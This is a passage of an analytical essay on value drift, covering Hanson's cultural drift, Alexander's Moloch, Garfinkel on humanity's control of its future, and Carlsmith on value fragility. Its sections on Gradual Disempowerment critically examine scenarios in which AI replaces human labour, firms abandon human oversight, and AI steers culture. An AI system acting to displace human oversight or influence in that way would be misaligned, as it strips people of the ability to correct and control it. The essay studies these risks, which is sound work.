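Since then, he argues, all the conditions have worsened. States merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, whose elites have since formed something close to a single world culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of wealth, health and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. People also admire activists who change norms, although the changes have little to do with what helps a culture survive.

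A small model shows how these conditions interact. Let *x* be the distance between a shared norm and the norm that would serve the culture best. In each generation selection removes a fraction *s* of that distance, and chance changes in the norm or the surroundings add a random step of typical size *σ*:

new *x* = (1 − *s*) × (old *x*) + random step

As long as *s* is above zero, the typical distance levels off at *σ* / √(*s*(2 − *s*)). This is about 1.2 steps if selection removes half the distance in each generation, and about 3.2 steps if it removes only 5 per cent. If the steps also become five times larger, the 3.2 steps become about 16 of the original steps. The norm follows a random walk without limit only when *s* is zero. This happens when every group has the same norm, however harsh life is, because selection then has no variety to act on.

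In this model, weak selection leaves a culture worse adapted than its ancestors were, but whether it collapses depends on how far a norm can stray before the society fails. Hanson doesn't estimate that distance, *s*, or *σ*, so his argument supports the claim that adaptation is getting worse more firmly than the claim that collapse will follow.

Readers have also questioned whether the world is becoming one culture. Elites were fairly uniform in the late nineteenth century too, and then divided again. China's rise and the splitting of the internet into separate communities may already be restoring some variety. Hanson replied that integration goes up and down but that the trend over centuries is unmistakable. Another critic thought that successful selection should reduce the number of cultures, since the worst ones disappear. That may explain the loss of variety, but a population that has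 lost its variety is still vulnerable when conditions change. A commenter on *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, which Hanson posted in October 2026, gave the example of an island species that learns to control its surroundings. Its local populations mix and become alike, and the harm appears only when a drought or a new predator exposes a weakness they all share.

### Norms that nobody can change alone

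Hanson's concern is with cultural features that can vary only across a large group. He excludes technology and business practices, which are improving at record rates because a single person or firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. In *Five Slogans* he says that every cultural feature has a minimum scale at which it can vary. A firm can change its own working habits, but no one can change alone what a whole society admires or when it expects people to marry.

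Many of these features are game-theoretic equilibria, in which each person does best by conforming as long as everyone else does. Suppose employers, friends and possible spouses all expect people to finish a long education before having children. A couple who have children at twenty may lose income and standing, even if everyone would be happier having children earlier. Their choice then looks like a failure, so few people copy it. Moral norms are especially hard to vary because people punish those who break them.

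Hanson uses biology to argue that these features are important. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's reconstruction of a talk he gave in 2024, begins with his claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. Some genetic features can vary easily among members of a species, while others define the species and change mostly when one species replaces another. He treats shared norms as the cultural equivalent of those defining features. The comparison is disputable, since cultures mix and borrow far more freely than species interbreed, and ideas have no clear equivalent of the test biologists usually use to tell species apart. But the point about scale does not depend on the comparison, because a society can be excellent at improving its tools and still have no good way to test its aims.

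### Why falling fertility is the main example

Hanson's clearest case is the worldwide fall in births. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he argues that a healthy biological species does not decline in times of plenty, peace and health. Fertility also depends on the kind of norm he has in mind, and in 2026 he named three that reduce births: marrying only after becoming established in life, putting great effort into each child, and staying longer in education. He also suspects that cultural drift is behind rising mental illness, overly complex law and excessive spending on schools and medicine, but these are weaker examples because people disagree about how much of each is too much.

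He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, and that innovation will almost stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who by his account double in number every twenty years, would then become dominant. If a group of half a million grew at that rate while the other eight billion people stayed constant in number, it would equal them in size after about 280 years.

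Hanson conceded to a critic that this was a naive extrapolation, though he thought it more likely than any other specific scenario. For it to come true, the groups would have to retain their children as members and keep their birth rates high while growing from small minorities into the majority, and perhaps do without the modern economies around them. He forecasts that they would eventually become rich and peaceful and begin to drift too.

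A reader of *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* pointed out that the success of such groups is itself cultural evolution, so Hanson should welcome it. This shows that selection between cultures has slowed but not ended. Hanson accepts this when he calls differences in fertility the main remaining selection pressure, but that pressure takes centuries to work, and he objects to what would disappear in the meantime.

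Some explanations of falling fertility do not require a failure of cultural evolution. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the decline to modern conditions that make childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Hanson himself lists nine ways habits that once served people well might now misfire. For example, contraception lets people satisfy old desires without having children, and pensions replace the support that children used to give in old age. He answers that a healthy process would have corrected such misfirings sooner. To estimate how much sooner, he asked five language models and took a middle answer of about 5.5 times, meaning that a correction that once took 50 years would now take about 275. These figures illustrate his claim but do not support it, because they come from the models' answers rather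 than measured rates of correction.

### Mismatch without a breakdown

The economist Nathan Nunn has studied a less drastic way for inherited norms to go wrong. In *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (2022), he argues that relying on tradition is often a good strategy because it spares people from working everything out for themselves. But traditions change slowly, so when circumstances change, people go on for a time behaving in ways that suited their ancestors, and Nunn calls the result mismatch.

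How much people should trust tradition depends on how stable their world is. Giuliano and Nunn tested this idea in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They measured how much average temperatures varied from one twenty-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900, then compared populations whose ancestors had lived in more and less stable climates. The descendants of people from unstable climates now value tradition less, and their customs have lasted less well.

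This work supports Hanson's premise that fast change makes inherited norms less reliable, but not his conclusion that the mechanism for correcting them has broken. Mismatch can occur even where variety and selection have not weakened, and it may shrink once conditions settle. The climate study also suggests that cultures can adjust how much they rely on tradition, although it does not show that they can do so within a few modern generations.

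The two accounts also seem to give opposite advice. If tradition is most useful in a stable world, people in a changing one have reason to trust it less. Hanson wants them to keep to tradition in their basic aims, with the slogan "Change Hows, Not Whys". The difference is smaller if we consider what people can learn from experience. A farmer can see within a season whether a new seed suits a new climate, but nobody lives long enough to find out whether a new view of marriage will help or harm a civilisation.

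### Hanson's change of emphasis in 2026

Hanson made feedback central to his argument in *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, posted in September 2026. He wrote that lost variety, weak selection and rapid change no longer seemed enough to explain how fast cultures had decayed, and he now gives more weight to a change in elite attitudes. In his account, philosophy, poetry and the arts had long been the most prestigious intellectual fields, but science and business were catching up through their visible successes. People in the older fields responded by prizing innovation too, although they had no comparable way to find out which innovations worked.

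Part of this history is doubtful. A commenter on *Five Slogans* noted that Giotto was transforming painting around 1300, and argued that the American constitution, a great political innovation, came before the scientific and technical advances it made possible. Even if Hanson is right about the elites, the revision changes his case more than he acknowledges. If a taste for novelty is the main cause, the remedy may be much easier than reviving hundreds of thousands of separate cultures, because people might lose that taste through argument, fashion or disappointment.

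Another reader gave examples of norms that people corrected after seeing the results, without any culture having to die. European families sent babies to wet nurses for centuries and then stopped. Industrial societies put children to work in factories and later banned it. Schools dropped methods from the self-esteem movement of the 1990s when the outcomes were poor. In each case, though, people could see the harm to particular children. Harm is much harder to notice when a norm leaves every family content but makes the next generation too small, so the examples weaken Hanson's general claim more than they weaken his claim about fertility.

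### Whether adaptive norms are good norms

Many readers object that adaptive does not mean good. Slavery and conquest have helped some societies to grow, but hardly anyone now considers that a reason to restore them. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants first needs those descendants to be adaptive. He applies this to democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, which he expects his readers to treasure. These were rare in earlier cultures, and he thinks they will last only as parts of a culture that can maintain itself.

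This makes adaptiveness necessary for a good future, but not sufficient. People can still prefer a worthwhile civilisation that lasts five centuries to a cruel one that lasts fifty centuries. Hanson's argument is strongest for those who care a great deal about the far future and want their values to have a place in it.

A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* noted that "adaptive" can describe either a culture's ability to spread itself or its tendency to help its members have children. Modern culture has won over most of the world, but its members have few children. A culture that recruits outsiders fast enough can survive low fertility for a while, as cities long did by attracting people from the countryside. The supply of outsiders runs out if everyone joins, so Hanson's argument is stronger for a world culture than for a local one.

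Much of the alleged drift may be norms becoming more reasonable, as people drop rules that rested on superstition or that richer societies no longer need. Women, for example, gained access to universities partly because people came to see that the reasons for excluding them were poor. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, answered that the rapid changes in norms are not mostly driven by reason. Neither he nor his critics have measured how much reason contributes.

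A norm can be more reasonable and less adaptive at the same time. Banning child labour made children more expensive to raise, which probably reduced births, but most people would still approve of the ban after long reflection. Such a change is progress by the values they would then hold. Hanson can accept this and still warn that the progress will be temporary if the societies behind it shrink. A commenter on *The Modern Mind's Fatal Flaw* argued more hopefully that people can make their goals coherent and stable by noticing where they conflict and revising them. Even if that is true, more stable goals would not make people's families larger.

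### Too much selection and too little

Bostrom fears that selection will become strong enough to remove everything except the drive to multiply, while Hanson fears that selection between cultures has become too weak to remove norms that lead to decline. They agree that whatever fails to compete will eventually lose ground. The growth model from Bostrom's argument fits the Amish as well as it fits uploads. Both could be right if there is too little selection among human cultures now and too much among digital minds later.

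They could also be right about different levels of the same society. Firms, performers and universities compete hard today inside a culture that has few rivals. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that such competition destroys variety. Competitors aim at simple indicators of success, the most efficient at this win, and their products and surroundings become increasingly alike. Tan finds this pattern in popular culture, academic life and the design of cities. The article argues a view and does not measure the loss of variety, but it describes how intense selection within a culture could use up the differences that selection between cultures needs.

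The two diagnoses lead to different views of a singleton. Bostrom thinks its great advantage is that it has no competitors, so it can protect what competition would destroy. Hanson thinks a lack of competitors is close to what caused the drift in the first place. He sees a kind of world governance already at work in the way officials everywhere copy one another's policies on medicine, finance, schools and nuclear power. *Will World Government Rot?* describes a worldwide community of policy-makers who are reluctant to depart from the consensus, and adds that a formal world authority would be a single point of failure for the planet.

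In that essay, Hanson mainly worries that a world government would decay. Large software systems become tangled and inflexible until programmers discard them, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. *Our Eight Great Contests* adds that farming empires did so in cycles of about 300 years, often because their norms and marks of status decayed from within. Biospheres and open industries keep improving because newer members replace older ones, but a world government would have no neighbour to replace it.

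These comparisons are suggestive, but none involves a world government, and *Will World Government Rot?* ends with questions about which kinds of system decay. Some organisations also renew themselves without dying. Hanson mentions the emperor Justinian, who had Roman law simplified and reorganised, though he thinks such repairs help software only temporarily. A singleton of Bostrom's more permissive kind might preserve many different societies and let them learn from one another, but Hanson doubts that it would go on tolerating them for centuries.

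### Hanson's remedies

The most direct remedy would be to bring back more poverty, war and disease, which would strengthen selection, but Hanson calls the harm severe and does not recommend it. Dividing the world into many small, separate groups would restore variety. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he contrasts this deep multiculturalism with the familiar kind, in which people eat different food and wear different clothes but share their basic norms. Deeply multicultural groups would also differ on matters such as marriage, authority and raising children. States rarely tolerate that much variety under one set of laws, and Hanson expects that the separation would also slow innovation.

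*Four Culture Fixes* describes options that need less isolation or none. People could found fertile religious communities that keep more of what modern culture values, though very few new sects survive and grow. They could also let profit-seeking firms run far more of life, since the population of firms improves even as individual firms decay. Hanson's examples include governments run for profit and investors who pay parents to raise children who will earn well. A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* observed that capitalist societies have the lowest birth rates, which makes this an odd cure for falling fertility. Hanson would answer that the decline comes from the areas of life that markets do not yet control.

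His other two options rely on betting markets and could use futarchy, a form of government he invented. Citizens choose a measurable goal, traders bet on how well each proposed policy would meet it, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast. To correct cultural drift, a group could choose as its goal its own influence, through children and culture, one or two centuries from now. Its leaders would gain when the market price of that forecast rose and lose when it fell. Hanson admits that few people care about such a goal, so he suggests goals that people might hold sacred and that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people live in space.

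These markets are attractive because their forecasts give feedback now about results that would otherwise take generations to appear. But traders would have to price events that most of them will not live to see, with few past cases to learn from. The citizens who choose the goal also belong to the drifting culture, and could replace that goal with an easier one. Hanson notes a related difficulty, that a group with sacred goals must keep setting new ones as it achieves the old.

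If futarchy worked, it would also weaken his case against world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says that existing kinds of government are too incompetent to run the world for long, but that futarchy might be able to. A large futarchy whose goal ruled out collapse might be what civilisation needs, but one whose goal was to preserve itself and keep its residents content might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank towards extinction. The objection to a singleton then depends on who sets its goal and whether anyone can correct a bad choice.

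Hanson returned to the problem of control in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, an October 2026 post about earlier authors who wanted people to steer cultural evolution deliberately. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued for this in 1971, and the biologist David Sloan Wilson did so in 2019, adding that it would take a world government devoted to human welfare. Hanson agrees that culture should be steered deliberately, but objects that none of these authors explained how to make leaders do it rather than pretend to while serving themselves and their allies.

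Hanson's most optimistic proposal, in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, is to let competition among AIs produce the adaptive cultures that humans no longer can. He observes that people seem more willing to let markets shape machines than human life. The proposal might work if machines with roughly human abilities, or uploads, arrive before civilisation declines. People could prevent this by loving AI so much that they shield it from markets, or by fearing it so much that they tie it to human culture. Hanson recommends an attitude somewhere in between.

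A reader asked why anyone would want machine cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious way for them to adapt would be to do without humans. Hanson expects human-level AI to push wages down to subsistence, and Bostrom expects the same of uploads. The proposal would therefore restore strong selection by creating the conditions in which Bostrom expects worthwhile lives to be outcompeted.

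## The argument that competing institutions already escape human choice

Bostrom's argument is mainly about agents that don't exist yet, and Hanson's is about norms that nobody can change alone. Other writers argue that competition between firms, states and political parties already produces results that few of the people involved would choose, and that it can do so without changing anyone's values.

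### How rivals give up what they all value

The best-known version of this view is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the god Moloch stands for modern civilisation at its most destructive, and uses it for a process with no mind behind it. Rivals compete on one measure, such as profit, votes or military strength. One of them finds a way to do better on that measure by giving up something else it values, and the others have to follow or fall behind. Once all of them have made the same sacrifice, their relative positions are much the same as before, but each has lost something it valued.

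One of his examples is a garment manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more, but who would then have to raise his prices and lose his customers to cheaper rivals. Those rivals may feel exactly as he does. Some invented numbers show why they are stuck. Suppose there are two firms, and each owner values paying decent wages as much as 3 units of profit. If both firms pay the same wage, high or low, each makes a profit of 6, because competition passes any saving on wages to the customers. If only one firm cuts wages, it undercuts the other and makes 10, while the other makes 1. Adding 3 for an owner who pays decently gives these payoffs, with firm A's first:

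| | Firm B pays decently | Firm B cuts wages |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pays decently | 9, 9 | 4, 10 |
| Firm A cuts wages | 10, 4 | 6, 6 |

If firm B pays decently, firm A gets 10 by cutting wages and 9 by not cutting them. If firm B cuts wages, firm A gets 6 by cutting them too and 4 by holding out. Firm A therefore does better by cutting wages in either case, and so does firm B. Both end up with 6, although each would get 9 if neither cut wages. The table leaves out customers, who gain from lower prices, so an outcome that is worse for both firms is not always worse for everyone.

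The owners could escape in several ways. A fine of more than 2 units for cutting wages would make decent pay the better choice whatever the other firm did. So would a stronger conscience, if each owner valued decent pay at more than 5 units. Repeated dealings can also be enough if each owner pays decently until the other cuts wages, and then cuts them forever. An owner who cuts first gains 1 unit immediately but loses 3 in every later round, and so ends up worse off on average as long as the chance of another round stays above one in four. With thousands of firms, however, it is harder to notice who cut wages first and to punish only that firm.

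*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes that people are completely selfish, and that making them even 5 per cent less selfish would change the result. In the table, however, both owners already care about their workers and still cut wages, so modest concern isn't enough. An owner with a stronger conscience would refuse to cut wages, but would earn a profit of 1 instead of 6 and might go out of business.

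This kind of selection makes the argument harder to answer than a puzzle about choice. In another of Alexander's examples, rats colonise an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, a group that has given up art to look for food loses fewer members each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, although no individual rat needs to have changed its mind. This is the growth-ratio model again, with art as the activity that slows a group's growth.

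Alexander also asks why the world isn't already much worse. One reason he gives is that people currently have more resources than they need to survive. Another is physical limits, since even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let people eat and sleep. Firms and politicians also often win by giving customers and voters what they want, and people coordinate through laws, professional codes and the habit of shunning cheats. He expects technology to weaken the first three protections. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer wages and conditions that attract workers, but it will no longer need to once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. He doubts that coordination will be strong enough to replace the protections that are lost.

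His examples of less intense competition are closer to everyday politics. When he wrote, only 9 per cent of Americans liked Congress, but 62 per cent of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person. Each representative wins elections by serving one district, even at the country's expense. This kind of competition keeps a bad arrangement in place, but it isn't a course toward disaster, because it doesn't reduce anyone to bare survival and may not get worse over time.

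Some of these arrangements have also improved without a central authority. Alexander counted poor statistical methods in science as a trap, because a researcher who adopts stricter methods alone will report fewer striking results. Scientists have since raised their standards. A researcher can help without giving up much by praising careful colleagues and criticising careless ones, which gradually removes the advantage of being careless.

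A commenter on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether competition must keep eroding values. The post describes a society on a frontier, where it can become more competitive only by giving up something it values, and vice versa. The commenter pointed out that this trade-off alone does not push society toward competitiveness. That would take a further assumption, such as selection strong enough to remove those who put their values ahead of competitiveness. Members of Congress and tenured scientists mostly do not face such selection, unlike the rats on the full island.

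Like Bostrom, Alexander doubts that one country could protect its values for long if others compete with it. He hopes instead for a superintelligent "Gardener", in effect a singleton, that would govern everything according to human values. He also sees some merit in the old argument for monarchy, that a ruler with no rivals is free to act for the good of all. But real monarchs have to keep their generals and officials loyal, and they compete constantly against people who want to replace them. A world ruler would face the same problem even without foreign rivals.

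### Whether humanity has ever controlled its future

The rise of farming is the usual historical example of a change that competition imposed. Alexander says that hunting and gathering may have been healthier and more enjoyable, but that farming peoples could outcompete hunter-gatherers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the same example to introduce the idea of an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi thinks such a future would be hard to avoid without world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders.

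In the Effective Altruism Forum post *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel argued that humanity has, in a fairly strong sense, never had control of its future, though people often describe the danger from AI as losing that control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would spread, states would grow more complex, slavery would become common or diseases would multiply, and nobody chose the modern world as a whole. He argued that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial.

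The history of farming is good evidence that unchosen change is normal. Many families presumably decided to plant crops, but none of them decided that their descendants would live under kings. So the fact that nobody is steering the world's present course is neither unusual nor, in itself, a sign of disaster.

Whether the shift to farming was harmful depends on whose values we use to judge it. Hunter-gatherers might have been appalled by the slavery, disease and rigid hierarchy that followed. Most people today would still not want to undo it, because they value things it eventually made possible, including cities, writing and their own existence. But their approval is weak evidence that the shift was good, because farming societies also shaped their values. Garfinkel adds that failing to take control is a loss only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than would have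 come anyway.

The example gives even less support to the claim that people cannot resist such changes. Bands that kept to hunting often lost their land to farmers, which shows that a small group can rarely hold out alone. But no one could foresee where farming would lead, and people on different continents had no way to make an agreement, so nobody tested whether a society that understood the change could have stopped it. Modern governments can see some of the choices before them and negotiate, although Garfinkel notes that they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons.

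In the replies to Garfinkel, one reader suggested that people might lose to AI the potential to control their future, even if they have never used that potential. Another went further, proposing that AI might be both the first and the last chance to take control. Either idea would make the coming change different from the rise of farming, which left later generations free to change course again.

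Garfinkel also distinguishes control over the long-run future from control over one's own life. The people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world without their knowledge, may have about as little influence on the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives. So even if humanity never controlled its destiny, that is no reason to worry less about losing the ordinary influence people now have as workers, customers and voters.

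### Institutions that need people

The strongest recent version of the institutional argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), starts from that ordinary influence. It explains why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have, and what could end this. It calls these systems "fairly aligned" at present, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, not that they are just or satisfy everyone.

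On this account, people keep institutions aligned partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on police who may refuse to obey.

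Culture depends on people in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful beliefs can spread, but that communities that suffer too much from them tend to fail in competition with others. Hanson thinks this check has already nearly stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues cite his work on cultural drift, but their main argument treats the check as something AI would remove. If Hanson is right, their view of present culture is too optimistic.

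Kulveit and colleagues observe that rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, can become less responsive to them. They also think that the need for an educated population helped push South Korea and Taiwan from autocracy to democracy. These cases support the idea that citizens have more influence when the state needs them, but they don't show how strong the effect is. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state that needs its citizens' taxes less does not always become less responsive to them.

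The rest of the argument is a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role. Firms that insist on human oversight would then lose to firms that don't. As wages disappeared, people would have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to please them. Governments could tax AI profits instead of citizens' earnings and automate their police and armies. AI systems would write, select and spread more of the culture, so an ideology could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

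In what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank toward zero. The paper compares this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools for making and sharing their art but little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines put them to more profitable use. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents could lose out in either way.

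An obvious answer is that people could do without wages if they owned shares in AI companies, or if governments taxed those companies and distributed the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that relying on taxation would make people dependent on the state at a time when it no longer depends on them. Against share ownership, they cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners remained comfortable for generations, so the example supports Kulveit and colleagues' fear of relative disempowerment much more than their fear that people would go hungry.

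The prediction depends on AI replacing human labour far more completely than it has so far. Kulveit and colleagues can already point to the incentives. AI companies push against some kinds of regulation, states race one another in AI research, and some people try to reduce the stigma attached to romantic relationships with machines. These are signs of pressure in the direction they describe, but they acknowledge that people still have a good deal of influence. Their work is therefore better evidence that institutions could escape human choice than that they already have.

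### Critics and the question of resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. In their scenario, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička argues that real societies also produce feedback in the other direction. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, and pressure governments to restrict a technology or use it differently. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

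Jedlička adds that people may react before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of very advanced AI might likewise cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a "social singularity". Such a reaction could slow AI down, reverse its adoption in some countries or lead to serious conflict, so a steady decline into powerlessness is only one of many possible futures.

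This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it is weaker against the underlying mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and stop it, and they propose limits on what AI may own, taxes on its revenue and rules that require human oversight. They worry that resistance would not last, because countries that gave up the benefits of AI would fall behind countries that did not. Jedlička shows that people are likely to resist, but not that they could keep it up under that pressure. His example of a bank run is also less encouraging than it looks, because a bank run is the kind of trap that Alexander describes. Every customer would be better off if nobody panicked, but each has reason to withdraw before the others do.

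Other readers have accepted central parts of the argument. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the paper's warning in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but says all the known solutions seem horrible to him. He thinks the problem is especially hard for anyone who rejects every collective means of steering the future.

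Kulveit answered sceptics differently in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He wrote that, in his personal impression, thoughtful people who readily discuss other dangers from AI seem to avoid engaging with this one, and he tried to describe common ways they do so. This may help explain why the debate has moved slowly, but it gives no independent reason to believe the prediction.

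### Changed values and ignored values

The two garment makers still care about their workers after they cut wages. Their behaviour has moved away from the reference values because their constraints changed, but their values have not drifted in the strict sense. Drift would begin if the owners came to believe that low wages were right, or if people who had never cared about wages took over the industry.

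Much of *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns human values that institutions would ignore. People who had lost their jobs and political influence might want exactly what they want today and be unable to get it. The values that steer society would change only if influence passed to someone or something with different aims. The cultural part of the argument is different because culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues cite the modern Western ideal of individual freedom, which many earlier cultures would have found wrong or hard to understand. A culture controlled by machines might therefore change what people want and then satisfy them completely.

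Garfinkel argues that people became less egalitarian and more willing to keep slaves largely because of the new technology and economy that came with farming, and that these changes in values were not why they took up farming. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of the year 1000 would have differed less than half as much as it did from the average society of 10,000 BC.

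One reader's counterexample was that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter a great deal and last a long time. He still thought that technology and economic change explain more over many thousands of years, but neither he nor the reader had a way to measure this.

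The difference affects how easily people could correct the course. People whose values an institution ignores have a grievance and may support a law or treaty that would address it. The garment makers would both vote for a minimum wage. Their grandchildren, brought up in an industry where everyone pays as little as possible, might see no reason to.

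## The reply that changing values need not be a loss

Those grandchildren would not feel that they had lost anything. Most people today feel much the same about their ancestors' values. They care less about honour than the ancient Greeks did, but they don't regret the difference, because to them it looks as if humanity changed its mind. If people living through the next thousand years of change feel this way too, it is hard to say who has been harmed, or why anyone should call the result unacceptable.

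### The appeal to a fixed standard

Writers who fear value drift answer that it doesn't matter how the people who change feel about it. On their view, "our values" names a fixed standard, and a future with other values is worse by that standard even if everyone in it is content. That is why Nesov, in *Value Deathism*, finds gradual drift no more acceptable than sudden change. His title likens accepting drift to persuading oneself that death is good because it is unavoidable. In both cases, he thinks, people let their beliefs about what is possible distort their judgement of what is desirable.

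One commenter replied that what is possible should affect what we want. For example, someone whose highest aim is to square the circle with ruler and compass should drop that aim on learning that it is impossible. But a society that cannot stop its values from drifting may still be able to slow the drift, whereas no effort could bring anyone closer to squaring the circle.

Another commenter asked whether readers regretted puberty, which gave them a powerful new desire without their consent. Few adults would want to be rid of that desire. But their approval has the same weakness as our approval of modern values, because it comes from the people the change produced. A third commenter pointed out that nobody would accept a thousand dollars if it meant their family would be tortured a minute after their own death. People plainly care about a future they will never see, and Nesov's argument depends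 on this.

Judged by a fixed standard, drift is bad almost by definition. If I rank possible futures by my values, a future steered by different values will usually rank below one steered by mine. People in that future could say the same about a future steered by my values. The argument therefore shows that drift is a loss by somebody's values, but not that anyone else should mind. Some people count a change as drift only if it is harmful. All drift is then bad by definition, but they have to show that the decline of Greek honour did harm before they can call it drift.

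### The abolition of slavery by three standards

Whether a change in values counts as a loss depends on the reference values, as the abolition of slavery shows. These might be the values people hold now, the values they would hold after reflection, or an objective moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

White slaveholders in the American South in 1800 would have seen abolition as a large and unwelcome drift in values, but by the values most people hold today, it was one of the best changes in history.

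Enslaved people in 1800 already wanted freedom. In the notation used earlier, they gave freedom a high weight *v* but had almost no share of influence *w*. Abolition was partly a shift of influence toward people who had opposed slavery all along. Whether abolition was good or bad by "the values of 1800" therefore depends on whether we count people equally or by their power.

What people would judge after reflection is harder to establish. *Don't Be An Asch-Hole* (2014) presents a thought experiment in which Southerners from the early 1800s come to the present and live for a few years among people who nearly all think slavery wrong. At home they met few abolitionists, read ancient authors who took slavery for granted, and heard many plausible-sounding arguments for it. If they came to agree with their new neighbours, it might be because they had learned how capable black people are, which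 would undermine some of those arguments. But it is not clear that they would learn many new facts, and they might simply be conforming. The title alludes to the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose subjects sometimes gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone around them did.

If slaveholders who spent years in modern society came to reject slavery because they learned new facts, then abolition corrected an error and brought society closer to what they would have valued had they known more. If they were conforming to the people around them, their conversion is not evidence of where reflection leads. A modern visitor who spent as many years in the old South might come to accept slavery in the same way.

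Some slaveholders might also have known all the facts, reasoned correctly, and still preferred to own people because they profited from it. By their own reflective values, abolition would still be a loss. Hardly anyone today would count that against abolition, which suggests that people who call it progress don't judge it only by what its opponents would have concluded on reflection.

Many of them rely on moral truth. If slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks, abolition was progress even if no slaveholder could ever have recognised it as progress, and moving away from the old values was no loss. This is the best case against calling value drift unacceptable in itself. Present values may contain an error as grave as slavery, and a future that repels us might be better than one we would choose. But nobody can compare a society with the moral truth directly. People can only use their own moral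 judgement, which depends on their current values and on how much they have reflected.

### Suspicion of other people and of one's later self

People who want to protect human values usually assume that humans can be trusted with them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests that assumption in *An even deeper atheism*, starting with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. A very powerful machine that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Yudkowsky suggests that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, small errors in it would soon destroy most of the value of what a machine built from it.

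Carlsmith traces the idea to a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a poor guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about familiar choices and still disagree completely about the best possible arrangement of all matter and energy. He borrows Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules agree that it is good to give to charity and wrong to rob the poor, but they would build very different worlds if each group pursued its theory without limit.

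The argument that value is fragile holds only if the correlation between two sets of values breaks down among extreme options. If every possible future were scored by both sets, and the scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, a future ten standard deviations above the average on one set would score about nine above it on the other. Someone with the second set of values would then have little reason to object. Carlsmith says that anyone who makes the argument has to explain much more fully when and why the correlation would break down.

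He then points out that the argument also applies to humans. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss or a life of perfect simulated experiences, outcomes that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy all value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. The two groups think alike in many ways, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so their aims conflict even when their characters are similar.

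More reflection might not improve our values. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so an AI that thinks hard about what it wants could end up with any of countless different goals. Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of people.

Carlsmith takes the suspicion of slightly different values to an absurd conclusion, which he says explicitly is not Yudkowsky's view. Someone might read a book, fall in love or have a bout of indigestion and never want exactly the same things again. If slightly different values ruin the future, people can't trust even their own later selves with it, and the only safe ruler of the universe is one's present self.

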